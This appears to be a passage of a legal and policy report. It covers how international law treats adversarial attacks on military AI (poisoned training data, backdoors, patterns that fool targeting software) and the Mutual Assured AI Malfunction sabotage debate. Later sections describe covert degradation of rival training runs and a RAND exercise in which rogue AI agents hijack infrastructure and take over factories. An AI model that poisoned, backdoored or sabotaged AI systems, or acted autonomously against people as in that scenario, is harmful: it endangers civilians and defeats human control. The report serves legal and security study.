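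White accepts that the clause would not supply detailed rules or solve the problem of attribution. Even if lawyers refuse to extend it, White thinks that asking whether they should shows how badly a sharp division between war and peace suits such operations. White's approach and Conti's would often lead to the same advice, to keep away from civilian data. But a government can drop a voluntary policy when it becomes inconvenient, and few outsiders would find out if the operation was covert.

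### Is there a gap in the law?

IHL does impose some duties in peacetime. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires states that are developing or acquiring a new weapon, means or method of warfare to check whether its use would be illegal. A state that planned to corrupt a rival's targeting data for use in a future war might have to carry out such a review. Major Emily Bobenrieth, another US Army lawyer, explains in Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams* that the United States has not joined the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Under the Pentagon's manual, not every cyber capability is a weapon, so poisoned pictures might escape review.

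White cites Bobenrieth as concluding that data poisoning falls within a legal gap. That overstates the conclusion of *Gaps and Seams*, which reports on a symposium panel about cyber operations that use AI during armed conflict. The article discusses poisoning as a danger to a commander's own AI, which could then produce unlawful results. The panel thought AI made existing duties more complex without changing how the law applies, and the article ends with the statement that "the question is not where the law is lacking".

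Bobenrieth and Watts (2024), in *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment*, call US legal doctrine "thin and ambiguous" on wartime cyber operations that fall short of an attack. This gap is in American guidance, not in international law as a whole. They expect it to matter more as armies spread out their headquarters and leave more decisions to small units, whose lawyers may have little experience of cyber law.

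If the agency swapped pictures on a server after a war had started, the operation would probably fall into that category, unless the agency expected the poison to cause injury or damage. During a war, IHL would apply to the operation, but the agency's lawyers would not have much clearer instructions. This qualifies White's view that IHL deals fairly comfortably with data poisoning once there is a conflict.

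### What governments said in 2026

At the UN meeting in July 2026, the first full session of a permanent cyber security forum called the Global Mechanism, governments discussed cyber operations in general. Switzerland, speaking for more than 30 states, proposed five areas of law for detailed discussion, beginning with sovereignty and intervention. The European Union said that over 100 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyberspace, individually or through a regional body.

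Several governments opposed a new treaty. South Korea said existing law was sufficient and states should concentrate on clarifying it. Cameroon was willing to consider new obligations if states found gaps in existing law. Israel warned against assuming that rules made for the physical world apply automatically to data, which it said lacks a meaningful physical form. If other states accepted that approach, the agency in the truck example would probably have more freedom to act.

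In its paper for the same session, China called for respect for "digital sovereignty" and said that countries should not face coercion over their choice of AI. Kurosaki reports that the United States opposed a separate group on international law within the new forum.

Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the position of France and the African Union, partly because more states now have valuable AI systems to protect. If that happens, breaking into a ministry's server to alter its pictures would be illegal even if the changes never caused a drone to make a mistake. An agency could avoid that rule by leaving altered pictures on public websites, where the harm to civilians is hardest to contain.

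## Who is responsible when a confused weapon kills: the turtle scenario

Once a war has begun, IHL clearly applies to an army that misleads its enemy's weapons. It is less clear which side has to protect civilians when one army's AI fires because of something the other army did. Jonathan Kwik, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, thinks this depends on what the side using the countermeasure intended or could foresee. Boothby would hold that side responsible less often.

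In *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (Articles of War, 2024), Kwik illustrates the problem with an invented massacre. An army called Alpha guards an occupied small town with AI-controlled guns. One Friday the guns kill dozens of civilians on their way home from the market. All the victims were carrying turtle figurines that a vendor had handed out that morning. After a public outcry, Alpha withdraws the guns. Weeks later, Alpha's investigators find that its enemy, Beta, had smuggled in the turtles, whose shells carried a pattern that made the guns' software classify them as rifles. The idea comes from the turtle model that MIT researchers 3D-printed in 2017.

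Alpha could blame Beta for the killings, while Beta could reply that it gave away toys and never controlled the guns. If both arguments succeeded, neither side would have had a duty to protect the villagers.

### What an attacker has to do

IHL defines an attack as an act of violence against the adversary. A printed turtle is not violent, so it is not obvious that handing one out qualifies. Cyber operations raised the same difficulty, and most lawyers now judge them by their effects. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects.

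Attackers have the heaviest duties. They must check that their target is military and take all feasible steps to limit harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule called proportionality. A side that isn't attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect those under its control, but it does not have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. If handing out the turtles was not an attack, only Alpha had to weigh the two, and Alpha knew nothing about the pattern.

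Alpha keeps some duties even if Beta was the attacker. It must monitor its guns and step in when they start to endanger civilians. Kwik limits this responsibility to interference that Alpha could have foreseen and identified.

### Five strategies

Kwik sorts countermeasures by whether their user wants the enemy's weapon to detect a target where there is none (a false positive) or fail to detect a real one (a false negative).

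| Strategy | What the user wants the weapon to do | Is using it an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Military false positive | Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Civilian false positive | Fire on civilians | Yes |
| Agnostic false positive | Waste its shots on anything except the user's forces | Yes, if the user could reasonably foresee harm |
| False negative | Ignore the user's forces | Usually not |
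| Random drop | Make more mistakes of any kind | Yes, if the user could reasonably foresee harm |

The first two are always attacks because the user intends the violence. The agnostic false positive is harder to judge because the user doesn't care what the weapon hits. Kwik gives the example of British deception in the Second World War, when false intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. The British presumably wanted to protect their military sites, not to get homes destroyed. A random drop can help an army just by making the enemy distrust a weapon and withdraw it.

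Lawyers have not settled how certain harm must be before it counts as foreseeable. Suppose Beta makes a weapon more likely to fire, but Alpha will not use it until next month, in a place Beta doesn't know. Kwik thinks the harm is too uncertain for Beta to make a proportionality calculation. If Beta instead degrades a gun that protects convoys, in a way that takes effect only in towns, Beta can expect the gun to shoot civilians.

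Kwik goes further than the Oslo Manual, a 2020 study by legal experts. Under the manual, a hacker is responsible for a weapon's indiscriminate fire if the hacker intended it. If the hacker only foresaw it, most of the responsibility stays with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer responsibility to the attacker in both cases, because even a careful owner often can't detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon misfires. This argument is strong for patterns that people can't recognise, but weaker for jamming, which any army flying drones today should expect.

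Intent is hard to prove, and Kwik suggests inferring it from the design of the countermeasure. A toy that the guns reliably classify as a rifle, given out at a market within their range, has hardly any innocent explanation. But Alpha holds the guns' records, and Beta could remove its patterns afterwards, so a neutral investigator might struggle to get evidence from either side. Kwik concedes this and says the framework mainly helps armies that want to obey the law.

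### Turtles, uniforms and tanks

The turtles make Alpha's guns mistake civilians for targets, so handing out the turtles was itself an attack by Beta, carried out with Alpha's guns. Kwik concludes that Beta broke the ban on attacking civilians, and that the people responsible could be liable for a war crime.

An attack must be "against the adversary", but the villagers in an occupied town may be Beta's own citizens. *Scenario 27*, a legal analysis by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE) of a case involving hacked missiles, looks at who controls the place where the harm occurs. Alpha controls the town, so by that reasoning handing out the turtles was an attack whatever the villagers' nationality. If Beta had handed them out in a town it held itself, by the same reasoning it would not have carried out an attack, but it would still have failed to protect civilians under its control.

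The result would probably be the same even if Beta had only wanted the guns to waste ammunition and had scattered the turtles in the street at night, because anyone could foresee that villagers would pick them up.

A uniform with a pattern that hides soldiers from the guns causes a false negative. It makes the guns fire less, so wearing it usually doesn't count as an attack. On a broader view, which Kwik mentions, seriously weakening the enemy's military capacity is enough to count as one. Which view applies makes little practical difference, because the uniform adds hardly any risk to civilians and its wearers could easily meet an attacker's duties. The same is true of the striped trucks in Ukraine, as long as a drone that misses a truck doesn't target a civilian vehicle instead.

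A pattern that makes Alpha's own tanks look hostile is a military false positive, and therefore an attack. Tanks are legal targets, but Beta still has all the duties of an attacker, including making sure that the pattern doesn't also make buses look hostile and considering who will be near the tanks when Alpha's guns fire. Kwik suggests triggering the effect only when few civilians are around. Beta could do that with a backdoor, but with a painted pattern it has much less control over when the guns fire.

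### Can a machine be betrayed?

Armies may use camouflage, decoys and false reports, but not perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing enemies by making them believe that the law obliges them to protect someone, and then betraying that trust. The classic example is a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots.

Suppose Beta's soldiers wear sunglasses that make Alpha's autonomous tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The tank holds its fire, and the soldiers walk past and kill the troops behind it. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, the treaty rule on perfidy, concerns acts that invite an adversary's "confidence" and lead them to "believe" something, but software has no beliefs. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the rule as covering only the deception of people, because a machine merely executes its programming. Beta also may not know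 why the sunglasses work, since it can't see which label the tank gives its soldiers.

By June 2026 Kwik had moved to the other view. In Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei, a doctoral researcher at Monash University, imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits the codes of a medical convoy. The enemy's AI holds its fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people. They argue that the rule against perfidy exists to keep signals of protection reliable, so it should apply whenever a weapon holds its fire because of such a signal. Otherwise, teaching weapons to spare ambulances would make them easier to exploit, and armies would have a reason to teach them less well.

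This is the more convincing reading, at least for transponder codes, which have a recognised meaning. The sunglasses are a harder case because a person would see only sunglasses. White and colleagues would still call using them perfidy if the designers aimed for a protected label and meant to exploit it. But if the designers wanted any label except "soldier" and got "ICRC" by chance, it is hard to say that they betrayed anyone's trust. A state could also claim that its AI discovered the trick by itself, and disproving that would probably require access to the system.

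The two readings differ less when a person is involved, because an operator who sees the false label and cancels a strike has been deceived in the ordinary sense. A violation also requires harm to people, so soldiers who used the trick only to destroy an empty tank would not have broken the rule.

A separate rule bans misuse of the red cross and similar emblems. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese, who works in defence technology, explain in Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) that this ban is absolute. Misuse is illegal even if it deceives nobody, so it doesn't matter whether the target was a person or a machine. But the sunglasses don't display a red cross, and lawyers disagree about whether an internet address or a message's metadata can count as a protected sign. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem with security certificates, which would be much harder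 to imitate.

### Human shields that do not exist

IHL forbids armies to use the presence of civilians to shield a military target. Suppose a pattern on the roof of Beta's ammunition store makes Alpha's surveillance AI falsely detect dozens of people there. Alpha calls off its strike because it expects excessive civilian deaths.

Kwik's first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because nobody is in danger. Kwik compares it to a case where Alpha hears a false rumour that families live next to the store and believes it without checking. The wording of the ban also supports this view, since there are no civilians whose presence Beta could use.

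Kwik accepts that the other side has reasonable arguments. The strongest one probably resembles the argument about perfidy. The trick works only because Alpha cares about civilian deaths, and a commander repeatedly fooled by imaginary crowds may start to ignore real ones. That harm is serious, but it comes later and through Alpha's own decisions, so it is a better reason to write a new rule than to stretch the old one.

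### Taking over a missile or knocking it off course

In a post from August 2026, Boothby distinguishes between taking control of an incoming weapon and deflecting it. If a defending state takes complete control of a missile and uses it to kill or destroy, there is a strong argument that the defender has become the attacker. If the defender only pushes the missile off course without choosing a new target, the violence still comes from the state that fired. Boothby expects many cases in between to be hard to classify. The turtle scenario is one of them, because Beta chooses the guns' victims without ever controlling the guns.

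In *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026), Maxime Nijs of Ghent University disagrees about deflection. In Nijs's example, a state jams the satellite navigation of drones heading for its military headquarters, and one hits a block of flats. Nijs considers the jamming an attack because the defender could expect some drones to crash and cause harm. But the attack was on the drones, which are legal targets, so the deaths in the flats are incidental. The jamming may still have been lawful if the expected civilian deaths were not excessive.

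On this view the defender also has to consider other ways of stopping the drones. Suppose ten drones are approaching, a drone that hits housing kills four people on average, and a jammed drone has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If the chance is 2 per cent for a drone that an interceptor brings down, the expected deaths are:

jamming: 10 × 0.05 × 4 = 2

interceptors: 10 × 0.02 × 4 = 0.8

If the interceptors were available and would protect the headquarters equally well, the defender would have to use them. Nobody can do this calculation reliably while drones are arriving, and Nijs accepts that it is difficult to predict where a jammed drone will fall. Commanders could do much of it beforehand by deciding which defences to use near housing.

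CCDCOE takes a third position on harm inside the defending state. In one of its examples, two states struggle for control of a missile, which crashes in a neighbourhood of the state under attack. CCDCOE concludes that the defender's hack was not an attack, because it was not directed against the adversary. Nijs avoids this difficulty by treating the enemy's drones as the target.

The state that launched the drones has not broken the rule against targeting civilians just because one drone hit the flats, since lawyers judge an attack by what the attacker knew beforehand. But it may have to make its weapons robust against known kinds of interference, for example by adding a second way to navigate. Nijs suggests that failing to do so could make its attacks indiscriminate.

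Nijs holds that the defender must weigh the deaths that jamming may cause, and that the launching state need not. Boothby holds that the launching state remains the attacker, so presumably it must still weigh those deaths. Either rule would protect civilians better than leaving the question unsettled, because then each side can choose the view that puts the duty on the other.

### A drone that lands in a third country

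Boothby also asks who would be responsible if a deflected missile fell on a state outside the war. Something similar happened on 7 May 2026. Three drones crossed from Russia into Latvia, and one exploded at an oil storage facility 40 kilometres from the border, according to Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures*. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had deliberately diverted Ukrainian drones from targets in Russia, but it is uncertain whether Russia meant them to enter Latvia.

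AI may have played a part. Some commentators think Russian jamming forced the drone to rely on its onboard software, which then mistook the Latvian facility for a similar-looking Russian one. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, this was a real case of a confused weapon.

According to Just Security's analysis, Russia violated Latvia's sovereignty whether or not it meant to. The UN Charter bans the use of force "against" another state, and under the analysis's reading, that word implies a purpose. An accident would therefore probably not breach the ban, but consciously ignoring the risk might. Russia had some warning, because Ukrainian drones had also strayed into the Baltic states in March, and one had hit the chimney of an Estonian power station. According to the analysis, Russia also broke the law of neutrality, which protects states outside a war, even if it didn't foresee the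 intrusions but could have.

Russia can't plead necessity, partly because its own illegal invasion of Ukraine created the emergency. A state defending itself against an invader would not face that objection, but it would still have to show that it had not seriously damaged its neighbour's essential interests.

### Microwave weapons and other people's electronics

Using a microwave weapon such as Leonidas to bring down a drone is almost certainly an attack, since the operator expects the drone to crash. The law is less clear about nearby electronics that stop working but are not physically damaged.

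Most state discussion of whether disabling a system counts as an attack has concerned cyber operations. CCDCOE lists Denmark, Israel and Peru among the states that count only physical damage. France, Germany, Japan and others think that disabling something can be enough. The ICRC agrees and applies this view to computers disabled by physical or cyber means, so it would presumably also cover computers disabled by microwaves.

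Suppose the beam freezes a nearby clinic's computers until someone restarts them. If only physical damage counts, the commander might not have to include this in the proportionality calculation. If loss of function counts, it would carry some weight, though less than permanent damage. Under either view, if the beam stops a ventilator and a patient dies, the death counts, provided the commander could have foreseen the death. Several states, including the US and Norway, accept that the foreseeable indirect effects of an attack matter.

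Nijs names directed-energy weapons as a possible alternative when jamming would endanger civilians. A drone that loses power comes down nearby, whereas a jammed drone may fly on for kilometres. The commander would have to weigh that advantage against the harm the beam could do to other electronics.

If a weaker pulse left the drone flying but unable to recognise its targets, this would be a random drop in Kwik's terms, and the operator would be responsible for reasonably foreseeable harm.

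### Poison that takes effect during a war

White argues that a later war does not bring peacetime poisoning under IHL. That argument is harder to apply to a backdoor, because someone still has to show the weapon the trigger. Suppose Beta poisoned the training data for Alpha's guns in peacetime so that they would fire at anyone carrying a certain kind of bag, then handed out those bags during the war. Handing them out would be a new act, and an attack for the same reason as handing out the turtles. Kwik considers backdoors the adversarial methods most likely to count as attacks, because whoever uses one controls when and how the weapon fails.

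If the poison needs no trigger, Beta does nothing new once the war has begun, so White's gap remains. Even poisoning during a war may not qualify as an attack, because the poisoner seldom knows when and where Alpha will use the weapon.

Alpha's share of the responsibility depends on how careful it was. An army that trained its guns' AI on unchecked pictures from the internet is more likely to have broken its duties than one that took reasonable precautions but missed a sophisticated backdoor.

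Kwik leaves two harder cases open. In the first, a poisoned language model gives a commander bad advice. The commander makes the final decision, so responsibility also depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the advice. In the second, an army slips a false member into an enemy's drone swarm, with effects that neither side could predict. Kwik's framework does not clearly assign responsibility in this case, because it relies on foreseeability.

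### Checking the weapon beforehand

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires reviews of new weapons, which could catch some of these problems early. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that more than 170 states are parties to the protocol, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out reviews. States usually keep the results secret.

Countermeasures may need a weapons review too. Buchan defines a weapon as an instrument that can be used to conduct attacks, which would include Beta's turtles. The turtles would fail the review because their only purpose is illegal. A camouflage uniform would probably not need a review, but a data-poisoning tool might in states such as France and Germany, which, according to Buchan, count some harm to data or computer functions as an attack.

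Alpha's guns would be difficult to review. Buchan lists hostile manipulation, unexplained decisions and poor training data among the main problems with reviewing AI. Reviewers can respond by requiring direct human control or by limiting a weapon to stable environments, which would rule out a busy market town. A person who had to approve each shot might have seen that the villagers were carrying toys. Reviewers would find backdoors harder to catch.

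Another problem is that armies update AI weapons often. Buchan thinks a weapon needs a new review only after a material change, while Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service. A drone retrained to recognise striped trucks does the same job as before, so it might not need a new review under Buchan's standard. But the new training pictures could be poisoned or cause new mistakes, which is a good reason to test the drone again.

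Boothby reports that Kwik has received funding to study how IHL, human rights law and the law on the use of force apply to defences against enemy AI. Boothby hopes the research will clarify the cases between taking over a weapon and merely deflecting it. According to the Asser Institute's *Dr Jonathan Kwik*, Kwik is also helping to draft a manual on international law and AI in warfare, a project running from 2025 to 2027. Such manuals don't bind states, but armies' lawyers consult them, and the Oslo and Tallinn manuals already shape the debate about hacked weapons.

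## Sabotage as a deterrent: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and the risk of escalation

A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project in the hope that the rival will never start it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, expect the great powers to deter one another in this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without suffering a devastating reply. Researchers at RAND and elsewhere doubt that the threat would stop a determined rival, and some fear that it could start a war by mistake.

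### Why rivals would sabotage each other

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state that alone had such an AI could develop new weapons fast enough to overpower all other countries, perhaps even disabling their nuclear forces. If the state lost control of the AI, the AI could threaten everyone. Other governments would therefore see the project as a danger to their survival in either case.

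According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the danger is likely to come mainly from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out all the research on their own successors. A lead of a few months could then quickly grow until nobody could catch up.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not reassure Russia. Rivals could also sabotage a leading AI project. The data centres that train leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, and they are too big and give off too much heat to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and only a few suppliers can make the best chips. The argument is that if every government knows the others can wreck its project, none will make an open bid for dominance.

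Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on sabotage before any attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

The 2025 paper makes both a prediction and a recommendation, which confused some early readers. It says it does not advocate attacks, but it advises governments to keep the threat workable, for example by building data centres far from cities. Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and estimates how likely the prediction is, taking China as the country that fears being left behind. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American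 AI by at least six months. If that happened, Delaney gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These are one person's judgements, and small changes in them have a combined effect. Raising each by ten points would make the result 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would make it 15 per cent.

### From spying to missiles

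Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible actions on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. States begin by spying on a rival's project. They then turn to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with the model or its training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model performs worse than expected. The next step is open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes on data centres follow, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these are probably unnecessary. The top step is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

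Delaney's list adds options such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables and assassinating leading researchers. It ends with nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and a high-altitude nuclear electromagnetic pulse, which would risk the nuclear retaliation that Vermeer describes.

Data poisoning belongs near the bottom of the escalation ladder, under covert sabotage. It is hard to detect and hurts nobody immediately, but it is a weak way to slow a large project. Planting a backdoor takes few documents, but making a model worse overall seems to require a large share of bad data. An insider might be able to add that much, but someone posting on public websites probably couldn't.

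A backdoor could still slow a rival by making it distrust its own model. Delaney suggests that China might insert one into an American training run, or merely claim to have done so, and that the US government might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes. A false claim requires almost no resources, but a government that made such claims often would become less credible.

Hendrycks and Khoja want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, so that it can back down before anyone launches a missile. Poisoning is a poor warning because it is done in secret, and a company that blames a disappointing model on a software bug will not know that it has been sabotaged.

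### Seeing a rival's progress

MAIM works only if each side can tell when the other is getting close to superintelligence. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that states will make two kinds of mistake. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, conclude that China was racing ahead, and sabotage a harmless project. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and respond too late.

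Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also comes from better algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had cost much less than its American rivals. Spies also have to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. Spying can raise tension too, because an agent who measures a rival's progress may also be stealing the means to catch up.

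Arnold worries most that each side will fear the other's mistakes. If a government looks close to superintelligence and thinks its rival is about to attack because of this, it has a reason to attack first, and the rival can reason the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without MAIM. Poor intelligence about rivals would be a danger in any race, but a government that has prepared sabotage and announced that it may use it can act on a false alarm much faster than one that hasn't.

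A related objection is that nobody has said exactly what would trigger sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast AI development with a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable. A state could approach superintelligence through many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion as a red line, a limit that triggers a response. They say sabotage would clearly be justified if a huge fleet of AIs was designing the next generation without human help. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.

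But the grid example involves an act that everyone recognises as hostile. A company that automates more of its research each month is doing what its competitors do, and may not know when a foreign government will start to see it as a threat. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that the recursion is about the latest possible place to draw a limit. If the recursion took only days or weeks, a rival would hardly have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years.

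Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It prefers limits that outsiders can observe much earlier, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Those limits would also restrict much useful AI.

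### Would sabotage do more than delay?

Developers can recover from many kinds of sabotage because, as MIRI points out, they track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy. In a 90-day training run with daily saved copies, engineers who notice on day 40 that something has been wrong since day 30 would lose ten days. If they discover the damage only at the end and can't tell when it began, they may lose all 90. Covert degradation is therefore most useful to the saboteur when it stays hidden, but hidden sabotage also deters least.

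Damaging the hardware might not stop a project either. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis had seen by April 2025, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. There were few of these games, and the players had to guess how well sabotage would work.

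In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, RAND's first reply to the proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) identified a deeper problem with the incentives. A government that gives in to the threat loses its programme, and one that ignores it loses, at worst, roughly the same thing, so it might as well keep going and hope that the sabotage fails.

This objection is strong if giving in means abandoning AI, but weaker if it only means avoiding an automated recursion, because a government can then keep its ordinary AI industry and the profits. Hendrycks and Khoja want to tie the threat to especially risky methods. They add that a state which raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked.

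Wildeford and Delaney note that a leading state could also race in secret, using underground data centres or spreading training over many sites. It might even hide its progress and threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that protected its project and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions. Other governments would then have the strongest reason to attack when they knew least about the project and were least likely to destroy it. These governments might well move straight to the upper steps of the escalation ladder.

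### When sabotage is worth the risk

A government that is thinking about sabotage has to compare what it might gain with what the victim might do in return. In its simplest form, sabotage is worthwhile if:

chance of success × gain from the delay > chance of being identified × cost of retaliation

The table applies this to three actions, with invented numbers. Gains and costs are in arbitrary points.

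| Action | Chance of success | Gain | Expected gain | Chance of being identified | Cost of retaliation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning training data | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 40 | 4 |
| Hacking a training run | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 |
| Missile strike on data centres | 0.8 | 150 | 120 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Only poisoning is worthwhile here, and only by a small margin. If the chance of being identified rose from 10 to 15 per cent, the expected cost of poisoning would be 6 and it would no longer be worthwhile. Hacking would become worthwhile if its chance of being identified fell below 20 per cent. Whether a covert action is worthwhile can therefore depend on how good the victim is at identifying the attacker. A missile strike is different because the victim will know who fired.

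Now suppose the government becomes convinced that its rival is about to achieve permanent dominance, and values any delay ten times as highly. The expected gains rise to 50, 200 and 1,200, while the costs stay the same. All three actions now pay, and the missile strike pays best:

poisoning: 50 − 4 = 46

hacking: 200 − 30 = 170

missile strike: 1,200 − 1,000 = 200

The probabilities of success and of being identified cannot exceed one, but a frightened leader can come to value a delay ten or a hundred times more. That valuation affects the calculation more than anything except the losses from the war that might follow. If the loss from retaliation were 1,200 points instead of 1,000, the missile strike would have no net benefit.

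The quality of intelligence also matters. If there is only a one in four chance that the rival is close, the expected gains fall by three quarters, to about 13, 50 and 300. Poisoning and hacking are still worthwhile, but the missile strike isn't. Poor information therefore rules out the most violent option first, provided that leaders admit how uncertain they are.

Experts disagree about whether the tenfold fear is justified. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a very advanced AI would not let a state safely disarm a nuclear rival. The rival could use decoys, keep its systems off networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. If so, it has much less to fear from falling behind. But Karl Mueller, who also worked on RAND's first reply, warns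 in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, even if they are wrong. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about military AI, and such hype could make leaders overvalue a delay.

The calculation also suggests that a country which blames others too readily will deter them less. Suppose a state has a 30 per cent chance of being identified if it hacks a rival's training run, but a 20 per cent chance of being blamed for some ordinary failure even if it does nothing. Hacking then adds only ten points to the risk:

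(0.3 − 0.2) × 100 = 10

That is less than the expected gain of 20 in the table, so the hack is now worthwhile. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't need attribution, since a project that might fail is less attractive whoever makes it fail. This is a reasonable argument about deterring the project. But deterring sabotage still depends on attribution, and without it both sides could end up sabotaging each other constantly.

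### Blaming the wrong attacker: RAND's exercise

RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents shows how much can depend on identifying the culprit. Starting in spring 2025, Smith and colleagues ran the same scenario four times with a total of 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

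In the first half of each two-hour session, a cyberattack took control of self-driving cars, drones, robots and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, with similar attacks reported around the world. The players did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

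The response the players wanted depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also stop China from moving in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks before it spread. They could hardly prepare to confront China while asking for its help.

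Players also leaned towards more aggressive action when they feared further attacks. A government in that position is likely to act before investigators have finished. The danger is greater if states are already sabotaging one another's AI, because a real loss of control could then be mistaken for more sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney add that an advanced AI could imitate another country's code and habits, and that an attack by a swarm of agents might have no clear operator.

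The players thought some measures made sense whoever was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The players also wanted the government to be able to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly and work out where it came from and whether an attack was deliberate. Private companies have most of the expertise for that.

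The exercise is limited evidence about how governments would behave, because all the players took the American side, nobody played China, and the designers decided that the culprit was an AI. The experienced people who took part found attribution decisive, but a real government might not wait for it.

### Retaliation in kind

A victim of data poisoning may retaliate in kind. Aaron Conti, whose Articles of War post proposes covert American poisoning, warns that rivals are developing the same methods. Reconnaissance software trained on corrupted terrain data could misread a battlefield. Targeting software might mistake friendly forces for enemies, and logistics software might rank essential supplies last. Conti recommends that the United States build better defences as well as offensive tools.

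Because the United States relies so much on open and foreign data, a poisoning contest might favor its rivals. A rival that can't poison a model in return might retaliate with a cyberattack or a trade embargo instead. That would raise the loss from retaliation for poisoning above the 40 points in the earlier table, and an increase of a little over a quarter would make poisoning not worth doing.

Conti also considers what happens if a poisoned system kills civilians. The rival may blame the United States, especially if it has found evidence of interference. It could do so even for deaths that the poison didn't cause. Suppose a rival's drones wrongly identify 2 per cent of civilian vehicles as military when their model is clean, and 3 per cent after poisoning. The poison is then responsible for one error in three:

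(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33

Nobody could tell which third. The rival could wrongly blame the United States for every death, and Washington could wrongly deny causing any. Outsiders would probably believe whichever side had published its evidence.

Conti recommends careful targeting, ethical oversight and information campaigns that shape world opinion beforehand. The campaigns would be awkward, because a government can't prepare the public for the consequences of an operation it denies. Conti also expects some rivals to keep using systems they know are damaged, as long as the systems still destroy things. Poisoning such a rival's weapons might make them more dangerous to civilians without taking them out of use.

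MAIM raises the same problem on a larger scale. If a saboteur quietly degrades a model and its owner never notices, the model may go on to run hospitals, power stations or weapons. An owner who did notice might still use it in a crisis.

### Riding out the race

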